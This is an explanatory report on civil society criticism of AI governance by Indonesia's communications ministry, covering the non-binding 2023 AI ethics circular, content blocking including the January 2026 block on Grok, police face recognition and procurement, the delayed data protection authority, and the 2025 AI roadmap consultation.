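# Civil society criticism of AI governance by Indonesia's communications ministry

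## The ministry, its critics and the AI ethics circular of December 2023

Indonesia has no statute devoted to artificial intelligence. Most of its AI policy comes from the ministry in charge of telecommunications, online content and digital services. This ministry was called the Ministry of Communication and Informatics (Kominfo) until late 2024, when President Prabowo Subianto's new government renamed it the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi).

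The legal force of a ministry rule depends on its form. Indonesian law ranks legislation in seven levels: the constitution, decrees of the People's Consultative Assembly, laws, government regulations, presidential regulations, provincial regulations and local regulations. A higher rule overrides a lower one. Ministerial regulations are outside this ranking but are binding when a higher rule provides for them or the minister acts within the ministry's powers. The ministry issued its first AI guidelines as a circular letter (*surat edaran*), which is weaker than a ministerial regulation. A circular gives official guidance, is also outside the ranking and carries no sanctions.

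The critics come from a small group of organisations. ELSAM, the Institute for Policy Research and Advocacy, does human rights research and lobbies on legislation. SAFEnet, the Southeast Asia Freedom of Expression Network, campaigns for digital rights, and ICJR, the Institute for Criminal Justice Reform, works on criminal law and procedure. EngageMedia, a digital rights and media organisation active across the Asia-Pacific, records reported AI incidents in Indonesia. University researchers, many of them lawyers, are also among the critics. Most of these critics have had some involvement in the ministry's work. ELSAM appeared at events with ministry officials through 2024, and SAFEnet and EngageMedia joined the ministry's working groups in 2025.

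### What the circular contains

Ministry officials shared a four-page draft of the circular on 27 November 2023. Nezar Patria, the deputy minister, told reporters that it would give companies ethical guidance without legally binding them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia pursues local softer approach to AI regulation* (2023). Minister Budi Arie Setiadi signed the final text, Circular Letter 9/2023, on 19 December and presented it three days later.

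The circular is addressed to businesses registered under code 62015, the industrial classification for AI-based programming, and to public and private electronic system operators, which are bodies that run digital services covered by Indonesian rules. The draft had covered only the code 62015 businesses. The law firm Hiswara Bunjamin & Tandjung's *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia* notes that the final version covers all operators that engage in AI-based programming. This leaves it somewhat unclear whether the circular applies to a police force or bank that buys a finished system and does no programming, although the circular's definition of AI activity includes use. Budi Arie said at the launch that foreign platforms such as Meta and Google should follow the guidelines while they operate in Indonesia.

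A 2021 ministerial regulation already required businesses under code 62015 to write and apply an internal policy on data and AI ethics, and the circular set out what that policy should contain. *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by another law firm, Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, identified only one key requirement in the circular, namely that AI programming be based on ethics, with corresponding internal guidelines.

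Under the circular's nine ethical values, operators are to be inclusive, humane and transparent, keep users secure and give them equal access, produce credible information and answer for it, protect personal data, respect intellectual property, and weigh the effects on society and the environment. The wording is mild. In the text reproduced in InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI*, operators mostly "need to pay attention to" the values. On transparency, they "can" give entitled users access to information about how they handle data. Information that AI produces must be trustworthy when it reaches the public, but the text gives no test of trustworthiness. The lines on personal data and intellectual property refer operators to existing legislation.

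Seven responsibilities follow. Operators should:

- protect the public, particularly where data is concerned;
- keep AI from setting policy or taking decisions on matters "concerning humanity";
- prevent racism and other conduct that harms people;
- use AI to improve innovation and problem-solving;
- carry out regulatory duties that protect users' safety and rights;
- give users, the ministry or the public information about the technology, so as to prevent harm;
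- pay attention to risk management and crisis management.

The line on decisions is the most substantive, and lawyers disagree about what it means. Both Assegaf Hamzah & Partners and Hiswara Bunjamin & Tandjung take it to bar AI only from being the *sole* determinant of such decisions. Neither the text printed by InfoKomputer nor the summary by Deradjat, Timur and colleagues (2025) in *TMT 2025*, a guide for lawyers, includes that word. A police officer who arrests someone after a face-recognition match would comply under the two firms' reading but might not if the word is left out.

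The ministry's circular includes no penalties, no office to receive complaints, and no right for an injured person to have a decision reviewed. It makes government, operators and users jointly responsible for oversight without dividing the work among them. It covers risk management in a single line and does not impose heavier duties on some uses of AI than on others.

### Guidance without sanctions

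Five days after the launch, analysts were calling the circular toothless because it was not binding. Hadi (2023) reported in *Indonesia's AI guideline toothless and ineffective, analysts say* that they advised the government to work instead on basic legislation such as the cybersecurity bill. In the same article, other experts defended the circular as a crucial step towards binding rules.

The case against unenforced guidance is that companies have an incentive to ignore it. Checking a system for bias, documenting it or holding back its release takes time and money, which a careless company saves. If nobody can penalise that company, the guidance has the least effect on the systems people most need protection from, and those harmed have nowhere to take a complaint.

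ELSAM made a milder version of this case. OpenGov Asia reported that its executive director, Wahyudi Djafar, described the circular as a valuable lesson for Indonesia in responding to AI in planned stages, with ethics first and policy and standards later. He also said it could protect citizens' human rights without holding back innovation. According to Gadjah Mada University (UGM), ELSAM helped organise a discussion on AI rules in March 2024 with the ministry and the university's philosophy faculty, and the speakers included a Microsoft director.

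On 26 June 2024 ELSAM presented its own proposal for AI regulation at an event held with the ministry, Microsoft and the newspaper Bisnis Indonesia. Wahyudi called there for a regulation that would be "more binding or legally binding", according to VOI's *ELSAM Submits AI Regulation Proposal That Is More Binded To Kominfo*, and cited the European Union, South Korea and Brazil as places already moving that way. The recommendations ranged from definitions to sanctions. They also included a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test new systems under supervision, according to Nugraha and Shinta D (2024) in *The Urgency of AI Regulation for Developing Countries*. The ministry aimed at the time to finish a ministerial regulation on AI within the year, and ELSAM wanted its recommendations to inform the draft. This is hard to count as opposition, because ELSAM was lobbying over the next step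 in a process that the ministry itself had announced.

The critics would keep voluntary measures. In *Kertas Posisi Masyarakat Sipil*, a joint civil society paper with contributions from ELSAM, SAFEnet and others, Pamungkas, kristin and Desyana (2025) call for legally binding rules alongside voluntary self-assessment, and a way to claim compensation for negligence.

Evidence that the circular failed to protect people is thinner than the argument. For EngageMedia, Desyana and Nasution (2025), in *Pemantauan Media 2025*, gathered alleged AI incidents from online news and social media. They found 8 from before the circular and 96 from after it, 74 of them in 2025 alone. The rise cannot serve as a verdict on the circular, because the use of generative AI was growing over the same period and press interest presumably grew with it. What happened after the incidents tells more. The two authors list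 ten cases that drew some response:

| Response | Cases |
|---|---|
| Competition ruling on Google Play's payment system | 1 |
| Government order suspending WorldApp over its collection of biometric data | 1 |
| Independent inquiries into AI-assisted cheating in university admissions | 2 |
| Arrests over fraud with deepfakes of public figures | 3 |
| Reports to the authorities about deepfakes | 2 |
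| University suspension of a student over fabricated intimate images | 1 |

The circular provides for none of these responses. The list may be incomplete, but it leaves more than ninety incidents with no known outcome.

Supporters of the soft approach answer that binding rules can come too early. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners judged ethical guidelines appropriate "for now", since they give developers principles to follow without curbing a young industry. BSA, a trade association of software companies, went further in 2025 and asked the government to declare its AI ethics guidelines non-binding. Some companies do accept voluntary guidance. In January 2024 Microsoft publicly committed itself to the circular's values, and Microsoft's *Indonesia's AI Moment for Southeast Asia* praised the document as a "progressive milestone". But a pledge by one of the world's largest software companies is little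 evidence of how a small lender or a local government office will behave.

The criticism now applies less to businesses classified under code 62015. Since 22 October 2025, Ministerial Regulation 15 of 2025 has required them to adopt internal policies on data and AI ethics and to report to the ministry every year on data management, security and governance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The regulation does not cover organisations that only use AI software, and the annual reports do not help people whom a system has harmed. The trade ministry has gone further for e-commerce. Its Regulation 19 of 2026 requires platforms to provide a way to complain about AI-generated information or have it corrected.

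### One list of values for every system

The circular sets the same nine values, in the same words, for a shop that runs a chatbot and for police who use face recognition. That standard is too lenient for the police and, if taken literally, demanding for the shop. A chatbot that gives the wrong delivery date wastes a few minutes of a customer's time. A face-recognition system that returns the wrong name can get a stranger questioned or arrested, and the person may never learn that software played a part.

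The usual alternative is a risk-based framework, in which duties increase with the harm a use of AI can do. Indonesian writers most often cite the European Union's AI Act as the model. It bans a few uses and requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, and most other software is subject to few or no requirements.

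*Clear and timely regulation key to Indonesia's AI ecosystem* (Haryanto, 2024) suggested in February that Indonesia could emulate the EU's risk categories while working out how AI might speed up innovation in health and trade, especially for small businesses. Haryanto considered the circular a sensible first step, similar to Singapore's. The harder problem in the article is who should run the system. Risk categories need an office that decides where each use belongs and settles disputes, and no rule had given anyone that job. Many people assumed it would go to the ministry, but the national research agency, BRIN, was leading work on a presidential regulation on AI, the financial regulator had published its own guideline for financial technology companies, and the cyber agency was drafting ethical standards.

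Pamungkas and colleagues class law enforcement and the military as high-risk users of AI. That would make the face-recognition case high-risk, but it classifies systems by user, whereas the EU classifies them mainly by purpose. Under a crude version of the civil society approach, a chatbot that answers questions about police opening hours would also count as high-risk.

Some of the incident data supports the case for tiers. Police had six alleged incidents in 2025, the most of any public body, all connected with electronic traffic ticketing. Desyana and Nasution rated 38 of that year's 74 incidents as minor to moderate, 30 as serious and 6 as disasters, which is roughly the range a tiered system is meant to sort. However, a direct loss of only 500 million rupiah (about US$30,000) is enough for a "disaster" rating. Tiers also have to be based on how AI is used rather than on the type of technology.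 Generative AI figured in 41 of the 2025 incidents and identity recognition in 12, so a framework that classed every chatbot and image generator as low-risk would miss much of the recorded harm.

Academic critics do not all favour the EU design. In *The directions of limiting the use of artificial intelligence through regulation* (2025), Melati, Nugroho and colleagues argued for legislating limits on AI sector by sector. They also found that Indonesia had no institution to supervise AI and no national standard for it. Their main example of a sector limit is a ban on AI-generated scientific papers, where the stakes are lower than in a wrongful arrest. The paper is mostly a reading of statutes, and it is more convincing on what the law lacks than on why limits should be set by sector.

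Under the circular, each operator decides how dangerous its own system is, and nobody checks that assessment. This weakens a possible defence of the circular, that its line on risk management leaves operators free to take more care where more is at stake.

### The ministry's replies

ANTARA (2023) reported that at the launch, the minister, Budi Arie, called the circular a guideline and a bridge to a more comprehensive law, and said that existing laws continued to apply. He never presented it as binding. Nezar Patria was firmer about existing laws, saying that anyone who misused AI could face action under the ITE Law, which governs online content and electronic systems, and the PDP Law on personal data, according to VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics*.

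The ITE Law applies quite broadly to AI. It treats an AI system as an "electronic agent", a device that acts automatically on electronic information for the person who operates it. According to Conventus Law, the operator is liable for losses unless the user's negligence caused them. That liability rests on general standards such as prudence, security and consumer protection, none specific to AI. The law's criminal provisions cover what people put online. Spreading a sexual deepfake can bring up to six years in prison under its decency article, and can also be prosecuted under the 2022 law on sexual violence. Desyana and Nasution, who describe both provisions, add that nobody has yet applied them successfully in court.

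The PDP Law prohibits people from unlawfully obtaining, collecting, disclosing or using someone else's personal data, which covers an app that harvests faces without permission. Article 10 also lets a person object to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or other significant effects. This is the most useful provision in either law for many of the harms that worry critics, but if an official signs off on an automated decision, it may no longer count as solely automated. Article 15 also lifts the right for law enforcement and national security purposes, so it hardly applies to the police face-recognition case. Deradjat, Timur and colleagues (2025) noted in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that the supervisory authority the law calls for was still missing in 2025.

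The two laws help least with harm that involves neither illegal content nor stolen data. Pamungkas and colleagues describe recruitment software that learns an "ideal" employee from a company's past hiring and then screens out disabled applicants, and they cite an Indonesian case from December 2024. They also describe women who work through apps and lose access to their accounts because face verification fails to recognise them. A suspended worker might try to object under Article 10, but a rejected applicant may not know there was anything to object to. Desyana and Nasution found that victims usually see only the finished product, and neither companies nor public bodies disclose which tools they use. Operator liability is of little use to someone who cannot tell that an AI system was involved, let alone whose it was.

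The ministry's best answer to the complaint about sanctions came from a senior official, whose view the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners recorded in January 2024. Article 40A, added to the ITE Law by its second amendment, makes the government responsible for a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem and lets it order operators to adjust their systems. The official suggested that the ministry could use this power against those who ignored the AI ethics requirements. On that view, the circular has some force because the ministry can back it with a binding order. However, this depends on the ministry choosing to act. An injured person cannot demand an order, and the law firm understood the wording to be deliberately broad, so operators can hardly predict when one might come.

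Nezar also argued that the ethical values would matter in court. The deputy minister told reporters that a defendant's adherence to them could soften the judge's ruling, and that a breach would "sharpen the judge's judgment to impose a severe penalty". Judges may well weigh such things, but only when sentencing someone convicted of an offence under another law. The software that screens out disabled applicants would have to break a criminal statute before a court considered whether its makers had respected inclusivity. Even then, the judge would not be obliged to consider a guideline outside the legal ranking.

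The ministry's own lawyers are more guarded than its politicians. Nandini, a legislative drafter in the legal bureau, concedes in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, an undated written reply to a student's questions, that a circular has limited normative force because it carries no sanctions and has no place in the legal hierarchy. Nandini defends the circular as a quick, flexible and temporary guide while slower legislation proceeds, and says the ministry issued it to fill a legal vacuum on AI. That fits poorly with Nezar's assurance that the ITE Law and the PDP Law cover the misuse of AI, since there would then have been much less of a vacuum to fill. On this point the legal bureau is closer to the critics than to the deputy minister.

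A stopgap is reasonable if it is short-lived, but the ministry's timetable kept slipping. In December 2023 Budi Arie promised to start on binding rules soon, but explained that a full law would have to wait for the parliament elected in 2024. By January the ministry planned to issue a ministerial regulation that year as a step towards such a law, according to Juwita (2024), in *Indonesia looking to introduce binding AI regulation this year*. Musa (2024), in *Microsoft*, reported that Nezar said in May that the rules would bind industry more strongly than the circular, and that the ministry hoped to finish them before the government changed in October. On 2 October, less than three weeks before the handover, the ministry was still describing AI regulations that it would prepare, and it now stressed that they would put innovation first, according to DataGuidance's *Indonesia*.

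In reply, Nandini cited two draft presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics, and said there was no current plan to amend the ITE Law for AI. Nandini did not mention a general ministerial regulation on AI. In late 2026, Morrison Foerster still listed the circular as Indonesia's interim national framework for AI ethics.

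## Content blocking, surveillance and data protection oversight, 2020 to 2026

Critics distrust the ministry as an AI regulator largely because of its other work. It orders platforms to remove content and blocks services that don't comply. It has also overseen personal data protection in place of the authority that the PDP Law calls for, and it is one of the government's biggest buyers of AI-related technology.

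Civil society's distrust predates the AI circular. In June 2020, in a case brought by SAFEnet and the Alliance of Independent Journalists, the Jakarta administrative court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully when it slowed and cut internet access in Papua and West Papua during the 2019 protests. The ruling left the government's underlying power in place, and in October 2021 the Constitutional Court upheld the ITE Law provision that lets the government block unlawful content.

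### Blocking under Ministerial Regulation 5/2020

The ministry issued Ministerial Regulation 5/2020, its main rulebook for private electronic system operators, in November 2020. It works in four steps:

1. **Registration.** Operators must register with the ministry before they serve Indonesian users, even if they are based abroad. The duty covers online shops, payment services, social media, messaging and search engines, among others. The ministry can block a service that fails to register, whatever its content.
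2. **Request.** Members of the public, government bodies, law enforcement agencies and courts can ask for the removal of prohibited content.
3. **Order.** The ministry orders the operator to take the content down within 24 hours. The deadline is four hours for urgent cases, which include terrorism, child sexual abuse material and content that disturbs the public.
4. **Blocking.** If the operator does not comply, the ministry can have internet providers block the service. It can also fine platforms that host users' content.

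The regulation also requires operators to open their systems and data to government bodies for supervision and to police for investigations, generally within five days.

SAFEnet and ELSAM object most to how the regulation defines prohibited content. The definition covers illegal material and also material that "disturbs the public" and public order. The regulation does not define that phrase, so an official can apply it to a protest video as easily as to a riot threat. A platform with four hours to respond to an order has little time to contest it, and no judge has to approve the order first. The two groups also see the data access rules as a threat to privacy.

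In 2022 the ministry defended registration as an administrative matter. Officials said that it put foreign and domestic companies on the same footing and protected consumers, and that the ministry had no interest in reading private messages. On 30 July the ministry blocked PayPal, Yahoo, the games store Steam and several other services that had missed the registration deadline. Users could not reach the money in their PayPal accounts, so the ministry temporarily reopened PayPal the next day to let them withdraw it. None of these companies was accused of hosting dangerous content, which makes the block hard to defend as consumer protection.

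Later blocks were about content. In August 2024 the authorities blocked the search engine DuckDuckGo because users could reach gambling and pornography through it, according to PPC Land's *Indonesia's data law faces court test* (2026). Three months later police arrested ministry employees suspected of shielding gambling sites from the blocks they were supposed to impose. The case gave critics another reason to want outside checks on the blocking list, since officials could also abuse it by leaving sites off.

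The ministry's automated tools have also drawn some criticism. In 2018 it began using a crawler, AIS, to search the web for pornography and other prohibited material. Digital rights advocates feared wider surveillance and censorship, and the ministry replied that the crawler searched only public content. A newer system, SAMAN, sends removal orders to platforms and tracks whether they meet the deadlines. It speeds up enforcement, but the meaning of "disturbs the public" remains unsettled, so the older objection to the regulation also applies to SAMAN. The 2026 debate over the draft presidential regulations included a proposal for human review of automated moderation.

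ICJR has mainly criticised the ITE Law itself. It has long campaigned against the law's articles on defamation and indecent content, which it considers so loosely worded that police can use them against victims. It supported Baiq Nuril, a school employee on Lombok who recorded a headmaster's sexual remarks. The Supreme Court convicted Nuril in 2018 of distributing indecent material, and the president granted her an amnesty the following year.

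### The block on Grok

The ministry first used its blocking power against a major AI chatbot in January 2026. Users of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, had been turning photographs of real people into sexualised images, some of which showed children. On 8 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. Two days later the ministry blocked Grok and summoned X officials, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026).

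Minister Meutya Hafid called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights, dignity and security. ANTARA reported that she also called them "digital-based violence" and said the block was meant to protect women, children and the wider public. The ministry relied on Regulation 5/2020, which requires operators to keep prohibited content off their systems, and did not invoke the 2023 circular.

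Malaysia followed within days. Experts interviewed by Ang (2026) in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* thought government action had probably been inevitable because such images had become so easy to make. The case for intervening was much stronger than it had been against PayPal, because the harm was specific, the images were plainly abusive, and xAI's first response had left the tool available to anyone who paid.

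The breadth of the order is easier to criticise. The complaint concerned image manipulation, but the ministry blocked the whole Grok application, according to the minister's statement as reproduced by the parliamentary library (Perpustakaan DPR RI, 2026). People who used the chatbot only for text lost access too. The block also did nothing about images already in circulation and gave the people in them no way to claim compensation.

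Indonesia's block on Grok seems to have worked as leverage. By mid-January X had restricted Grok's image editing and was discussing how to restore access, according to OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Pornography Concerns* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor. OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Sexual Content Concerns* (2026) records that the government was still threatening a permanent ban later that month. The ministry restored access on 1 February, after X had set out its safeguards in a letter, and warned that it could block Grok again if it found further violations. X was also under pressure from other countries, however, so the Indonesian block was not solely responsible for the changes.

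### What the government bought

The dispute over surveillance concerns the state's use of AI. In *Menelusuri Jejak Pengadaan Teknologi AI oleh Pemerintah Indonesia Tahun 2021-2024*, written for EngageMedia, Alamsyah and Razmawardhana (2025) traced spending by ministries and national agencies on AI-related technology. They searched public procurement records for 28 keywords, including "face recognition", "chatbot" and "cloud computing", and compared planned purchases with completed ones.

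They found 264 planned packages for 2021 to 2024. Agencies completed 199 of them, at a total contract value of 4.71 trillion rupiah (about US$280 million). The other 65 never went ahead, and the agencies did not clearly explain why. Half of the money came from two buyers:

| Buyer | Contract value (rupiah) | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| National police | 1.24 trillion | 39 |
| Communications ministry | 1.07 trillion | 25 |
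| Attorney General's Office | 473 billion | 4 |
| Finance ministry | 126 billion | 11 |
| Manpower ministry | 119 billion | 17 |

These sums overstate spending on AI in the strict sense. The communications ministry spent about 946 billion rupiah of its total on cloud services for the national data centre, which stores records for other public bodies and would have been needed even without AI. But the search left out local governments and some purchasing methods, which makes the figures too low in that respect. The police figure is more reliable because nine face-recognition contracts worth 606 billion rupiah make up almost half of it.

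Alamsyah and Razmawardhana then judged the purchases against British government guidance on buying AI, under which agencies should establish a need, assess risks, consult the people affected and evaluate the system once it is running. They found little sign of any of this. Spending on consultancy, which could have paid for feasibility studies and risk assessments, was only 62 billion rupiah, or just over 1% of the total. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because an agency can assess a system with its own staff. The missing evaluation reports are stronger evidence, because an agency that had tested its face-recognition system and found it accurate would have good reason to publish the result.

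The study's main example of harm dates from April 2022, when a crowd beat the academic Ade Armando at a demonstration in Jakarta. Police used face recognition to identify suspects and published their faces. Two of the people identified had nothing to do with the attack. Police conceded that the technology was not completely accurate, but the study found no sanction for the officers involved and no procedure for compensating the people they had wrongly named.

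The same study describes errors in electronic traffic enforcement (ETLE), for which police signed at least 11 contracts worth a combined 96 billion rupiah. Cameras ticketed an ambulance carrying an emergency patient and a city bus driving in its own lane. Police explained that the system reads number plates automatically and cannot judge the circumstances. The study concludes that neither face recognition nor ETLE comes with a way to correct mistakes. This criticism fits face recognition better, because vehicle owners receive a confirmation letter and can dispute the violation, whereas police send no such letter before publishing someone's face as a suspect's.

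The part of the study most damaging to the communications ministry concerns its temporary national data centre. Ransomware attackers disabled the centre in June 2024, and with it the services of more than 280 public bodies. Prosecutors later opened a corruption case over the centre's procurement and named five suspects, including the ministry's former director general for informatics applications, who had also been in charge of enforcing Regulation 5/2020.

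The study recommends that agencies publish performance reports and their reasons for choosing suppliers. It also calls for a mandatory human rights impact assessment and proportionality test before police deploy systems such as face recognition, and for an independent body to oversee public-sector AI.

### Police and prosecutors

Police use of AI goes well beyond those contracts. The University of Oxford's July 2026 profile of Indonesia describes several systems:

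- The 2023 version of ETLE combines number-plate and face recognition and can match drivers against the national population registry.
- Patrol cars in East Java carry a mobile version, INCAR, which adds a speed gun.
- Through the Binmas Online System, village officers file security reports that feed a central database, and police headquarters can use it to predict unrest.
- Police have used video analytics with face recognition to secure large events, including the Asian Games.

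Of these, the link to the population registry probably matters most for privacy, because a camera connected to it can in principle identify by name any adult who passes, rather than only identifying vehicles by their plates.

Prosecutors' use of AI is harder to assess. The Oxford profile found no reported case of a prosecutor using AI, although the Attorney General's Office is adding it to its case management system and trained prosecutors across the country in December 2025. According to Alamsyah and Razmawardhana, the office had already completed four contracts worth 473 billion rupiah by 2024. The money may have gone to storage and networks, or prosecutors may be using tools that nobody has reported.

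The Oxford profile found no AI framework for criminal proceedings and no guidelines for police, prosecutors or judges who use AI, but general law still applies. The new Criminal Procedure Code, in force since early 2026, requires electronic evidence to be authentic and lawfully obtained, and a defendant could challenge a face-recognition match on those grounds. But the defendant would first have to know about the match, and Indonesian law does not explicitly require evidence to be disclosed to the defence. The PDP Law adds little protection because it has an exemption for law enforcement. These gaps may help explain why the profile found no court case about AI tools in criminal proceedings.

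ICJR has challenged the general powers behind such tools. In 2011 two of its lawyers and Wahyudi Djafar, later of ELSAM, won a Constitutional Court ruling that interception must be regulated by a law rather than a government regulation. When parliament debated the new Criminal Procedure Code in 2025, ICJR argued that the draft let police search, seize and intercept with too little control by judges. It does not appear to have taken a public position on the AI circular or the ministry's later AI drafts, so its criticism of the ITE Law and police powers is not evidence that it opposes the AI rules.

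### The missing data protection authority

An independent data protection authority would be the obvious check on the police and the ministry. The PDP Law of October 2022 requires one, but leaves the president to establish it and decide its design by presidential regulation. The authority is to set policy, handle complaints, investigate violations, settle disputes out of court and impose administrative sanctions.

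Members of parliament had refused to put the new data protection agency under the communications ministry, so the two sides compromised and agreed that it would answer to the president (Janti, 2022, *President to control new data protection agency*). "Don't call it independent, the terminology is not clear," said Johnny G. Plate, the minister at the time, adding that the agency would be part of the executive.

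Wahyudi, then at ELSAM, doubted that an agency within the executive would punish other parts of the executive. If the agency had the same rank as a ministry, Wahyudi asked, "is it possible for the agency to impose penalties on other ministries?" The bill also set prison terms and fines for individuals and companies but was unclear about how to punish public bodies. Rizki Natakusumah, a member of the parliamentary commission, replied that the law bound both public and private bodies and that the president would surely understand the problem. This reply does not resolve Wahyudi's objection, because it relies on the president's goodwill, while the critics wanted a guarantee in law.

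The law gave organisations two years to prepare, until 17 October 2024. Its obligations then applied in full, but the body meant to enforce them did not exist. The ministry continued to supervise under its more general rules on electronic systems. According to ANTARA, it told parliament in February 2026 that it checked apps and websites for compliance, took reports from the public and searched daily for illegal sales of personal data.

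A year after the deadline, Pratama Persadha, who heads the cybersecurity research institute CISSReC, judged that the law was falling far short of public expectations, in VOI's *Cyber Expert Says Implementation Of PDP Law Is Still Far*. Even so, the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia counted at least 23 criminal and 7 civil cases involving the law, in *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* (2026). In one of the civil cases, three former contract workers are suing over credit checks they say they never agreed to. Courts can therefore do part of the authority's job, but only for people who know what happened to their data and can afford to sue.

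Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026) reports the ministry's procedural explanation for the delay, which Alexander Sabar, its director general for digital space supervision, gave to parliament in February 2026. Drafting took from late 2022 until 2024. The president gave permission to proceed on 4 March 2025, an interministerial committee discussed the text until September, and the law ministry began checking it against other legislation in October. These steps explain the delay but do not justify it, since the law's two-year transition was nearly over by the time drafting finished, and the president gave permission almost five months after the deadline.

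The draft became public at the end of February 2026 and gave critics a new reason to doubt the authority's independence. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, the authority would sit outside the ministries and the president would appoint its head. But it would report to the president through the communications ministry, and its first staff would come from the ministry's data protection unit. Earlier in February, the ministry's secretary general had promised a body that would report directly to the president. Deputy minister Nezar Patria confirmed in July that the authority would report through the ministry, but said it would still work independently.

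The draft gives the ministry no operational control over the authority, so the reporting line may be a formality. The arrangement is still awkward because, if another attack hit the national data centre, the authority would have to use former ministry employees to investigate the same ministry that passes its reports to the president.

Outside pressure grew during 2026. In April, legal scholars at Gadjah Mada University published a policy brief on the law's institutional problems, according to UGM Faculty of Law's *Accelerating the PDP Law* (2026). In June, five citizens asked the Constitutional Court to rule that the authority must exist in practice, as the court announced in *Urgensi Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi Diuji ke MK* (2026). One of them reported the misuse of a relative's bank account data. The petitioners also argued that an independent body would be better able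 to act against government institutions. In late October, the Center for Indonesian Policy Studies, a think tank, called for an independent authority to start work soon and for civil society to help write the rules, according to Prayoga's *CIPS Desak Pemerintah Operasikan Otoritas Pengawas Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2026).

The government signed the data protection law's detailed rules, Government Regulation 33/2026, on 16 July, but copies began to circulate only in late August, according to *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows* (Juwita, 2026). The regulation sets fines of up to 2% of annual revenue, which can be reduced to zero, according to *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan* (Untari, 2026). Sanctions apply from 16 January 2027.

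The most important part for AI is a note in the regulation's official explanation that names artificial intelligence as an example of the "new technology" that triggers a data protection impact assessment (Rajah & Tann Asia, *PDP Law Updates*, 2026). The organisation must describe what it does with people's data, show that this is necessary and proportionate, and set out how it will reduce the risks. This duty is binding, but the missing authority is supposed to write the technical rules for these assessments and be available for organisations with high-risk systems to consult.

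In July Nezar said the presidential regulation creating the authority would be finished in about two months, but it was still unfinished on 4 November 2026. That day a ministry official told ANTARA that the draft was in its final stage and had gone to the president through the State Secretariat, Harian Jogja reported. The official added that the ministry had prepared a task force to continue supervision during the handover. No report of a presidential signature had appeared by early December.

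## The 2025 AI roadmap and who was consulted

The ministry wrote its national AI roadmap far more quickly than the rules for a data protection authority. In March 2025, deputy minister Nezar Patria set a three-month deadline for the roadmap, according to ANTARA's *Ministry sets 3-month deadline for completing AI utilization roadmap*. The ministry missed the deadline, but on 8 August it published a draft white paper for comment, along with draft ethics guidelines that built on the 2023 circular. The white paper updates a 2020 national AI strategy that had not kept up with generative AI, as Azhar explains in *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap*.

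### The task force

A task force of 443 people from government, universities, industry, civil society and the media worked on the roadmap, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia seeks public input on AI roadmap and ethics rules* (2025). It had seven working groups: ethics, policy, infrastructure and data, use cases, talent, industrial research and innovation, and investment. EngageMedia, SAFEnet and the digital literacy group ICT Watch took part in four of them. *Civil Society Position Paper* (Pamungkas, kristin and Desyana, 2025), the English version of the joint civil society paper, lists these as ethics, policy, talent, and infrastructure and data.

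The paper names no civil society members in the other three groups, which covered some of the most important subjects, including use cases and investment. Use cases are the areas where Indonesia wants to apply AI first, and the white paper's priority sectors include politics and security as well as health and education. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia eyes sovereign AI fund to drive development, document shows* (2025) reports that the white paper recommended a "sovereign AI fund" managed mainly by the country's new sovereign wealth fund.

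On 7 August Nezar said that the discussions had taken about 21 meetings in almost six weeks, and that a single meeting could draw 300 to 350 people, according to VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed, Expected To Be Completed By* (2025). That is about one meeting every two days, which is easier for organisations with staff to spare. If 300 people share a three-hour meeting, each can speak for about half a minute. Smaller sessions and written comments may have influenced the text more, but the ministry does not appear to have published minutes showing who proposed what.

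The ministry had also run a policy dialogue with the British government, with more than 100 participants over seven sessions. Nezar wanted its findings to serve as a basis for policy, but the two governments did not launch the report until 28 July, according to VOI's *Komdigi Launches AI Policy Dialogue Country Report, Becomes The Basis For*. By then the task force had only a few days of scheduled discussions left.

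### Three weeks for comments

The white paper was 179 pages long. Anyone could download it with the ethics guidelines and a response form. Comments had to be emailed by 22 August. The ministry later extended the deadline to 29 August, according to VOI's *AI Presidential Decree Is Expected To Strengthen Regulations For The Use* (2025), so the public had three weeks to comment rather than the two some accounts give.

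The clearest complaint about the timetable came from BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. BSA (2025) called the timetable rushed and warned that the ministry could miss valuable input from experts, companies and civil society. It asked for an extension to 19 September and got a one-week extension.

Civil society groups made a broader complaint in their position paper, which called for "meaningful participation", meaning the involvement of affected people from the start of an AI project and throughout its use. They finished the paper before the three-week consultation opened, so it does not assess that consultation. On 11 September, almost two weeks after comments closed, EngageMedia posted *Official Launch*, in which Rochmah (2025) still described the public consultation as planned for the last quarter of the year. EngageMedia may have expected a later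 round, or the article may have been out of date when it was posted.

Three weeks is workable for a trade association with policy staff, or for a group that had followed the drafting from inside the task force. It would have been much harder for a drivers' union or a disability organisation new to the subject, and these were the groups the ministry needed to hear from, according to the position paper.

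Officials also left themselves little time to use the comments. When Nezar spoke on 7 August, the ministry had already prepared both the roadmap and a presidential regulation on AI. On the day comments closed, he said the draft regulation would be done in September, which would have allowed a few weeks for revisions. But in October the minister, Meutya Hafid, said officials had completed the roadmap regulation in August and sent it to the State Secretariat, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (2025). Only a weekend of August remained after comments closed, so if her date is right, officials either finished the text before the deadline or barely changed it afterwards.

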